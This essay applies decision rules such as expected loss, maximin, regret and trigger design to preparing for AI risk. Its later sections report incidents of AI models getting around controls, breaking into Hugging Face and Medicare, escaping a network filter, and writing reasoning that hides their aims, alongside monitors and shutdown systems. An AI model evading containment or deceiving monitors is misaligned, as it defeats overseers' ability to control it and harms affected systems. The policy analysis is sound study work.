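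Fermi's ten per cent was the chance of a chain reaction, but Rabi treated it as the chance of dying. If a chain reaction had a one-in-five chance of leading to a bomb that killed them, their risk was 2%. Rabi was still right that whether a probability is negligible depends on what is at stake. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking every precaution. Szilard soon borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium for an experiment that settled part of the argument. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons that a chain reaction would need, in a single afternoon.

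People who worry about AI often tell this story about Szilard and Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Fermi reconsidered. Szilard describes no change of mind and says their difference lasted throughout.

### One table, four rules

Rabi's answer leaves open how much precaution a 10% or 2% chance justifies. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for the next ten years of AI. It can wait, prepare moderately by securing hospitals and power stations, or prepare fully by also strictly limiting what AI companies may build. The table gives invented figures for the total loss from each choice, in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing and the value of any benefits that preparation delays.

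| Choice | Slow progress (60%) | Fast progress (38%) | Disaster (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 70 | 10,000 |
| Moderate preparation | 20 | 60 | 4,000 |
| Full preparation | 150 | 160 | 2,000 |

A planner who prepares only for the likeliest outcome, slow progress, will choose to wait, because waiting does no harm in that case. The planner would make the same choice even if the disaster were a thousand times worse than the table assumes. Anyone who builds a budget around a single central forecast is using this rule, probably without meaning to.

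Expected loss takes every column into account. For waiting it is

0.60 × 0 + 0.38 × 70 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 226.6

The same sum gives 114.8 for moderate preparation and 190.8 for full preparation, so moderate preparation is best. This rule is a special case of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally. Expected utility theory lets a planner count a ruinous loss as worse than its dollar value, because each dollar matters more to people who have few left. Here, full preparation is best only if each dollar lost in the disaster counts as at least 2.9 ordinary dollars.

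Two other rules don't use probabilities. The worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. The regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a loss and the smallest loss possible in the same state. If the disaster comes, a government that waited loses 10,000 when it could have lost 2,000, so its regret is 8,000.

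| Choice | Loss in the likeliest state | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | **0** | 226.6 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Moderate preparation | 20 | **114.8** | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Full preparation | 150 | 190.8 | **2,000** | **150** |

Full preparation is the best choice under both the worst-case and regret rules, and would remain so even at absurd prices. If full preparation cost $1,900 billion under both slow and fast progress, its worst loss would still be $2,000 billion and its largest regret $1,900 billion, both lower than for moderate preparation. But its expected loss would be more than sixteen times that of moderate preparation.

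Oddly, adding a bad option can also change which of the other options the regret rule selects. Suppose an adviser proposes a reckless plan that would gain $3,000 billion under slow progress, lose $60 billion under fast progress and lose $200,000 billion in a disaster. Nobody using either expected loss or regret would choose it. But if progress was slow, a government that had prepared at all would now regret missing the $3,000 billion gain. The largest regret becomes $3,020 billion for moderate preparation and $3,150 billion for full preparation, so the choice under the regret rule switches to moderate preparation.

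### How far planners can disagree about the probability

Nobody can defend exactly 2% as the probability of an AI disaster, so a planner needs to know how far it could change before the best choice did. Let p be the probability of disaster, keep fast progress at 38%, and give the rest to slow progress. The expected losses are then:

- waiting: 26.6 + 10,000p
- moderate preparation: 35.2 + 3,980p
- full preparation: 153.8 + 1,850p

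Waiting is best if p is below about 0.14%, full preparation is best if p is above about 5.6%, and moderate preparation is best in between. The upper limit of that middle range is about forty times the lower one. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance and the median AI expert gave it 5%. Both estimates fall in the middle range, so if the two used this table, they would both choose moderate preparation despite disagreeing about the probability.

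They might find it harder to agree on whether the protection works. If moderate preparation reduced the disaster's cost only to $9,000 billion, rather than $4,000 billion, it would be the best choice only if the probability of disaster were between about 0.8% and 1.7%. At 2%, the government should prepare fully. Spending a month testing whether the backup systems work may therefore be more useful than spending it refining the probability estimate.

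For a single measure, there is a simpler calculation. If the measure costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does, its expected saving is p × L. It is worth buying when

p > C / L

A port that can avoid a $60 million loss by spending $3 million on backup controls should buy them if the chance of needing them is above 5%. This calculation counts only the part of the loss that the controls would prevent. If they would prevent only half of the $60 million loss, the threshold rises to 10%.

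The same ratio gives the limits in the larger table. Without a disaster, moderate preparation costs on average $8.6 billion more than waiting. In a disaster, it prevents $6,020 billion of damage (the 6,000 difference in the table plus the 20 spent on preparing), so the limit is 8.6 / 6,020, or 0.14%. Going from moderate to full preparation costs another $118.6 billion and prevents another $2,130 billion of damage, so the limit for that step is 5.6%. Each extra step needs its own test, because a sensible first step can make an expensive second one look justified when it isn't.

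### When to guard against the worst case

The worst-case rule makes more sense when nobody can put a probability on the disaster. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks some risks from AI may be of this kind.

The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions for using the rule: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could suffer something unacceptable under the other options. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, compares two bets. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. Most people who don't know the odds should take the second, since the extra $50 isn't worth much to them.

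Full preparation in the worked table fails the second condition because it costs $130 billion more than moderate preparation if progress is slow, a difference governments care about. Sunstein makes a similar complaint about real policies. A precaution that costs almost nothing needs no special rule to justify it, and people argue about the expensive ones. He also imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and serious ordinary hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed the worst-case rule, it could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

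Many economists object that the rule assumes an infinite fear of risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it relies on probabilities that, by assumption, nobody has. But he thinks such complete ignorance is rare and regulators can usually give a range, such as 1% to 5%. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if the benefits are at the bottom of the range.

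A planner without probabilities could also treat every state as equally likely. With a probability of one third for each state, the expected losses in the table are about 3,357 for waiting, 1,360 for moderate preparation and 770 for full preparation, so the method favors full preparation. Sunstein calls this method arbitrary, and its result does depend on how the planner divides the states. If the planner had listed thirty kinds of slow progress instead of one, the disaster's probability would drop from one third to one in 32, and the method would favor moderate preparation.

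Sunstein would use the worst-case rule when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution sacrifices little. He also thinks strong protection is reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting would be imprudent, even if some precautions prove unnecessary. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also leans toward such protection because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and because politicians may delay without good reason when a measure costs money now and brings benefits much later.

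Past uses of the rule are a reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. AI might be a better candidate for the rule, but people presumably thought the same about genetically modified crops.

### When the possible loss has no limit

The table stops at a loss of $10,000 billion, though some disasters could be far worse. Suppose that loss is the first in a series of possible disasters, each ten times as costly as the last and one-fifth as likely. A government that waits has a 2% chance of the first, which adds $200 billion to its expected loss. The second adds $400 billion, the third $800 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead one-twentieth as likely as the last, they would add $200 billion, $100 billion,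 $50 billion and so on, and the total would never pass $400 billion. Both series have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are much likelier than under a bell curve, but only the first series makes the expected loss infinite.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that real catastrophes can be like the first series. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that people can learn a lot from data about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones, which are too rare. Because nobody knows exactly how fast the probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse, the sensible forecast has a fat tail. If each remaining unit of consumption also becomes more and more valuable as people approach ruin, the expected value of saving an extra unit for that future is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

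Weitzman was mainly thinking of climate change. From 22 studies, he estimated a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C, figures he called "wildly uncertain". He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change was the most critical, a judgment he admitted was based on little more than intuition.

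An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the loss, but Weitzman points out that the answer then depends on the cap. In the first series above, stopping after three disasters gives an expected loss of 1,400, and stopping after five gives 6,200. The fifth disaster would cost $100 quadrillion, which is roughly what all living people would be worth at $12 million each. An analyst who also counts future generations would include a sixth disaster.

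Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows this with a simpler version. Let c be what people have left to consume. As c approaches zero, its probability is proportional to c^k and its utility to −c^(1−α), so a small k means a fatter tail and a large α means a stronger dislike of risk. Expected utility is finite only if

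α < k + 2

It is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 but infinitely bad when α = 3.5 and k = 1, so a fat tail alone is not enough to make it infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also thinks it unrealistic to treat ruin as infinitely bad. If it were, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He adds that extreme outcomes matter to a decision only if the decision affects them. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be no reason to prefer one policy to another. On climate, he found that evidence from the distant past sets an upper limit on warming, and that historical collapses in consumption were not extreme enough for the theorem to apply.

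The last reply doesn't apply to AI, because nobody has comparable historical evidence about it, but the other two do. A planner can treat an AI catastrophe as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and should consider how much of the loss each measure would prevent.

Weitzman is right, though, to object to analysts who set small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0". Setting the 2% in the worked table to 0 would make waiting look $8.6 billion cheaper than moderate preparation, and leave the government exposed to the full $10,000 billion. This objection doesn't depend on the theorem, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his "simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

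### Vanishingly small probabilities

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange choices when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger with no weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him another 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He hands over the wallet because his expected net gain is 99 happy days.

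Pascal's choice reflects a view that philosophers call fanaticism. On this view, a gamble with any probability of winning above zero is better than any sure benefit if the prize is large enough. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) rejects this view and recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

Ignoring very small probabilities requires a threshold, and any threshold is hard to defend. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* surveys the proposals, including the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that people may ignore probabilities below roughly one in a billion. But a planner can divide any risk into smaller ones. A 2% chance of a cyberattack could be twenty million different attacks, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole 2%. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023)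 raises the related problem that some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists arbitrariness among the main objections to ignoring small probabilities.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it leads to worse problems. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives one argument for accepting it. You have a year to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, or else immediate death. If you accept, he offers a hundred years, with the probability multiplied by 0.999 again, and so on. Every trade looks good, since the reward grows tenfold and the risk hardly changes. But after 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21. To avoid that result, you have to refuse one of the trades or deny that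 a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The argument isn't decisive, because some of the principles philosophers use to support fanaticism contradict each other.

A planner doesn't need to settle this dispute when the risk is a few per cent. A 2% chance is 200 trillion times as large as the one Pascal gave the mugger, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. If anything, people tend to ignore probabilities they should take seriously. Wilkinson cites one experiment in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

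Even a disaster with a probability of a few per cent can lead to a Pascal's mugging if the proposed action would hardly affect it. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint of beer, and relies on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will change humanity's future. Suppose the disaster has a 2% chance of happening and a donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. The donation then has a one-in-50-billion chance of making a difference, so all the puzzles about tiny probabilities apply. A government programme that would more than halve the damage has a 2% chance of making a difference, so ordinary expected-loss reasoning is enough.

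### A minimal argument for caution about AI

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to justify caution about AI with as few assumptions as possible. Chappell starts from the claims that people will build superintelligence sooner or later, and that a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years. Chappell argues that nobody can be confident humanity would survive long afterwards, and that people shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction, or of humans losing their power to shape the future. AI therefore warrants urgent research and precautions, though Chappell leaves open what form they should take.

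The 1% is the chance of superintelligence, just as Fermi's 10% was the chance of a chain reaction. If superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 0.2%, which is enough to justify moderate preparation in the worked table. If the chance is one in ten, the risk is 0.1%, which is too low to justify it. But extinction would be far worse than the table's disaster, so a smaller risk of it would justify the same preparation. The argument supports some precautions, but with a starting figure as low as 1%, it needs further assumptions to support expensive ones.

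One reader replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because today's language models aren't a step towards it. Chappell answered that superintelligence is likelier in a decade when AI progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. The reader's estimate is very hard to defend in December 2026. Even Erdil, who expects a long wait, gives at least a 10% chance that AI systems doing AI research will cause explosive progress within three years.

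The same reader argued that companies and governments already take AI risk seriously, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The first point is a reason to check what extra spending would add. The second would defeat the argument if true, because research that prevents none of the loss isn't worth funding, however likely the disaster is. Chappell admitted not knowing enough about safety research to answer the second point. But researchers can at least study how existing systems misbehave, including real cases such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

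### Restricting liberty on disputed beliefs

Besides doubting the numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say officials owe an explanation to the people they restrict, especially when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would force the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts of such risks in their own decisions.

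The objection applies mainly to the limits that full preparation would place on AI companies. Moderate preparation mostly means spending public money on hospitals and power stations, and governments routinely base such spending on disputed forecasts, as they do in defence.

Defenders of restrictions can also reply that allowing a dangerous release depends on its own controversial belief, that the risk is acceptable. If that belief is wrong, the release will harm many people who never agreed to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that liberal states have always needed a better reason to stop someone from acting than to leave them alone. That answer is persuasive while the danger is speculative, but becomes less so as evidence builds up.

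A measure is also easier to defend if it is justified across a wide range of probabilities, such as 0.14% to 5.6%, because officials don't have to defend one disputed number. Some reasonable people will still fall outside the range. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a chance so small that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't tell it from zero on the published graph. Those forecasters shouldn't be expected to accept a ban on open models because someone else puts the risk at 3%. A government should therefore demand much stronger evidence before banning something than before buying backup generators.

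### Risks on the other side

Precautions can themselves cause harm. Sunstein points out in *Paralyzing Principle* that a government trying to guard against every risk would have to forbid every choice, "including no step at all", because inaction is risky too. Strict limits on AI could delay a cancer drug or a system that detects epidemics early, and the people who would have benefited may never find out.

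The worst-case rule handles lost benefits especially badly. In Sunstein's example, it would ban a new technology that would gain $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. He thinks it can make sense to choose by the best case instead when two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case.

A planner can add lost benefits to the expected-loss calculation. In the worked table, the expected loss from moderate preparation is $111.8 billion lower than from waiting. If preparation would also delay useful AI systems, at a cost of more than about $114 billion whenever there is no disaster, waiting becomes the better choice. The delay could also increase the chance of another catastrophe, such as an epidemic that AI would have helped to stop. If that catastrophe would also cost $10,000 billion, an increase of just over 1.1 percentage points in its probability would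 cancel the advantage of preparing.

Money spent preparing for a possible disaster cannot be spent on harms that are already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices. Suppose the government has $20 billion, enough for one programme. Moderate preparation for the disaster would reduce expected losses by $111.8 billion after its own cost. If an anti-fraud programme costing the same amount would prevent $150 billion of losses, it would save $130 billion after its cost, and the government should fund it first. Preparing for the disaster would still be worth the money, so it may be better to increase the budget and fund both.

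## Choosing what to do now and what to hold until a trigger

Even a planner who can pay for every worthwhile programme doesn't have to start all of them at once. Some measures are useless unless work begins years before they are needed. Others can be delayed with little harm, and a few months of new evidence about AI may show that they are unnecessary or aimed at the wrong danger.

Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they can protect anyone. The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts that Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The 2025 edition describes a partial solution in which companies and governments prepare measures in advance and introduce them when new evidence of a risk appears. For this to work, someone must first decide which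 measures can wait.

### Sorting the measures

A planner can sort measures by asking four questions about each one:

1. How long is the lead time, counting approval, hiring and testing?
2. What does it cost, including any benefits it delays?
3. Can the organisation reverse it later?
4. Does it help in several futures, including one in which AI progress is slow?

Measures with long lead times or many uses start now, while costly or restrictive ones wait for a trigger. A health ministry worried about AI-assisted attacks might fill in the answers like this (the entries are invented).

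| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Reversible? | Useful if progress is slow? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of patient records, with practice at restoring them | 1 year | Low | Yes | Yes, against ordinary criminals | Start now |
| A team that can test AI systems | 3 years | Low | Yes | Yes, when buying software | Start now |
| Legal power to disconnect a supplier's AI | 2 years | Low until used | Yes | Rarely | Pass the law now, use it on a trigger |
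| New control software in every hospital | 4 years | High | No | Partly | Pilot now, the rest on a trigger |
| A ban on AI agents in hospitals | 1 month, once the law exists | High | Yes, but patients lose treatment meanwhile | No | Hold for a trigger |

The first two rows are resilience measures of the kind that Kapoor and colleagues favour. Sarma and colleagues similarly would build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems whatever the forecast, but they think strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is close. They warn that rules written too early can favour large companies over start-ups and weaken defensive uses of AI. They also warn that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if nobody sets a limit.

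The third question also applies to doing nothing. A government can lift a ban in a day, but once a company has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody can recall them. A restriction on publishing weights may therefore deserve an earlier trigger than its drawbacks alone would suggest.

Different measures also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible. But a retraining system takes years to legislate and set up, so that work has to start before the effects appear, even if the government spends little on retraining until people lose work.

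### A staged example

The hospital software is the hard case because it is slow and expensive. Suppose it costs $10 million and takes four years. The ministry could first spend $1 million on a pilot, choosing a design, signing the contracts and converting one hospital. It could then convert the others in a year and a half for the remaining $9 million. There is a 10% chance that attackers will get AI able to disable the hospitals. If they do, each year without protection would cost $100 million.

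Assume that the danger is at least four years away, that the ministry will recognise a warning two years before it arrives, and that the pilot will be finished by then. If the ministry waits for the warning, it starts a four-year programme two years before the danger, so the hospitals are exposed for two years. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- waiting: 0.10 × (10 + 2 × 100) = 21
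- full programme now: 10
- pilot first: 1 + 0.10 × 9 = 1.9

The pilot is far cheaper because the ministry buys the rest of the programme only if it needs it, and can still finish in time. If no warning came, the hospitals would be exposed for a year and a half even after a pilot. That would raise the pilot's expected cost to 1 + 0.10 × (9 + 150) = 16.9 and make the full programme the best choice.

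| Warning time | Waiting | Full programme now | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | **10** | 16.9 |
| 1 year | 31 | 10 | **6.9** |
| 2 years | 21 | 10 | **1.9** |
| 4 years | **1** | 10 | 1.9 |

The best choice therefore depends on the warning time. Starting the full programme now is best if the warning is shorter than about eight months, the pilot is best if it is from about eight months to about three years and eleven months, and waiting is best if it is longer than that.

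The pilot also has to shorten the work that remains. Many pilots show that a product works but leave contracts and hiring for later. If this one still left three and a half years of work, it would cost 16.9 even with two years' warning, and the ministry would do better to build everything at once.

Suppose a working trigger would give the ministry two years' warning, but there is a chance m that the trigger misses the danger altogether. The expected cost of the pilot plan, in millions of dollars, becomes 1.9 + 15m. This stays below 10 as long as m is less than 54%, so even a fairly unreliable trigger justifies staging here. The ministry should set its trigger to go off easily, because a false alarm makes it spend $9 million unnecessarily, while a missed alarm leaves the hospitals exposed for eighteen months, at a cost of $150 million.

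### How to write a trigger

A usable trigger specifies what to measure, who measures it and how often, at what level the organisation will act, and what it will do. "We will act if AI becomes dangerous" doesn't qualify, because people will argue about whether it has become dangerous.

A trigger should rest on a measurement that would change people's minds. In a survey soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. Many already expected AI to succeed on RE-Bench's day-long research problems by 2027, so a trigger tied to those problems would have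 gone off without changing many minds. The figures are rough because only 18 people took part, but any organisation can ask its own managers the same question before it chooses a test.

The level is where most people would go wrong. A trigger has to fire at least one lead time before the danger, and when the measured quantity grows by doubling, that puts it much lower than intuition suggests. If D is the dangerous level, L the remaining lead time and d the doubling time, the trigger level is

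T = D / 2^(L/d)

Say the ministry thinks the danger begins when AI can do hacking tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a working month.

| Remaining lead time | Trigger level if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger level if AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 18 months | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 years | Less than 1 minute | 1.4 hours |

At the faster pace, the trigger for a four-year programme would have been AI's success at one-minute tasks, which nobody would have accepted as a reason to rebuild hospital software. The programme therefore has no practical trigger, so either it starts without one or a pilot has to shorten it first. An eighteen-month programme has a realistic trigger, but in December 2026 it's too late to use it for this danger. The best models already finish tasks of about a working week in METR's newer tests. If they are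 about as good at hacking, they have already passed both eighteen-month levels in the table, and month-long tasks are two doublings away, or about seven months at the recent pace.

L should include the time it takes to notice that AI has reached the trigger. If the ministry tests AI every two months and needs another month to report the result and reach a decision, L rises from eighteen months to twenty-one, and the trigger drops from 5 hours to 2.8. The doubling time may change, so it is safer to use the shortest one that seems plausible.

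The trigger should also be tied to an action that people can carry out the day it is met. Somebody must already have the money, the authority and a signed contract. The action also needs a rule for when to end it, because otherwise it may outlast the danger.

### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers in AI policy are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on them with AI companies, described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. People who disagree about whether the ability is near can still agree on the commitment. Sceptics give up little by signing, because they expect the condition never to be met.

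OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar conditions for halting release or development in other companies' policies, along with timetables for testing.

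Critics expect organisations to miss their triggers, move them or measure them too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, yet no single result changed policy much. They advise against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because it is hard to choose a threshold in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They prefer triggers that prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

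Their objection is strong when the response is a new law, which a legislature can't sensibly enact automatically, but weak when the response is cheap and easy to reverse, such as stopping a training run for a day. But if a trigger only calls for reassessment, people can easily satisfy it by holding a meeting without deciding anything. A middle course is to fix in advance who must decide, by when, and what happens if they don't. For example, if the ministry's committee hasn't decided within thirty days, the next stage of the hospital programme starts anyway.

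Companies can also change a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risks have really changed. Shared triggers would reduce the temptation to do this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. According to the article, the proposal does not specify the first level or how to pass the check, which are the parts a company would want to change.

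Late measurement is the most serious problem, since a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. OpenAI added safeguards before the confirmation, and other organisations should do the same. A trigger that fires when a model *may* be dangerous causes more false alarms, but it saved more than three weeks here.

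### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July several OpenAI models got around their controls during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped many of its research runs. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI already had a framework of thresholds, but the break-in and early evidence about Astra prompted the pause, and the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

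OpenAI also wrote a better trigger, one that requires staff to justify continuing the work. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. That is a lot for an alarm, but well worth it if it prevents another break-in.

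A real incident soon tested the trigger. On 20 September a model in training, which wasn't supposed to have live internet access, found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, they missed it by about two hours. The monitoring worked, but the response to the alarm failed, and few people test that step because a drill interrupts expensive work.

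OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the two conditions for resuming, which make this a proper stand-down rule: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further simulated attacks on the system. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI won't resume training that particular model and plans a new run instead.

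OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models, described in *Control Room*. It is meant to halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and to stop output if the system itself goes down. The second feature matters as much as the speed because nothing else took over when the September stop failed. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with September's two and a half hours because they exclude the time before somebody decides to stop the job. Under the August limits, an alert could take 30 minutes and the staff's check another 30, so a model might still run for an hour before that decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that work now pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet, which should remove most of that hour for this kind of incident.

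Some alarms also depend on what a model writes while it reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this text doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity and actions too, so they could still detect a problem when the written reasoning is misleading.

A company could require evidence of safety before each run instead of waiting for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the escape, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Under this rule, a missing measurement stops the run, whereas an ordinary trigger would let it continue. The documentation is still only as reliable as its assumptions, and OpenAI's own safety argument in September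 had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

So far OpenAI has mostly set, measured and acted on its own triggers. In November it began letting four outside groups, including METR, assess its safeguards from inside the company under conflict-of-interest rules, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Politicians disagree about who should decide when to slow or stop a dangerous system. Stan reports that one bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order it, while another would leave the decision to the companies. California's governor has told officials to advance a shutdown mechanism and to check regularly that it works. Such a mechanism may reach only part of a system, because large models run in many data centres and their developer may not control all of them.

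### Declarations and deadlines

Governments have been slower to write triggers than companies. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The French government published its text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the same opening the next day in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch publication states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

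The signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common risk limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the call too weak. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in three months after it happened, and a promise with no time limit would arguably have allowed that delay. A 72-hour deadline would add almost no burden for the signatories and would let an auditor check whether they kept the promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so even a good deadline would not have applied to many of the most capable developers.

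On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, as they might with a trigger, but a fixed date takes no account of how fast the danger is growing. If AI's time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, negotiators who base the framework on the systems of November 2026 will finish when AI can do tasks ten times as long. An agreement alone also wouldn't protect anyone, and if setting up inspections took another two years, they would begin in late 2029. Governments could shorten this delay by starting some of the work as a pilot before they agree on the rest, for example by training inspectors and settling on a common form for incident reports.

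### Counting false alarms

Anyone who sets triggers to go off easily will have false alarms, and should count them honestly. This is hard because a danger that never came may still have been worth preparing for, and the preparation may have prevented it. Because the three cases below are famous, they show the consequences of a wrong warning but not how often warnings are wrong.

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine flu, and tests suggested that it had infected about 230 others on the base. The virus resembled the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people before officials suspended it on 16 December. By then doctors had noticed cases of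 Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. A later study counted 532 vaccinated people with the syndrome, 32 of whom died, and estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people.
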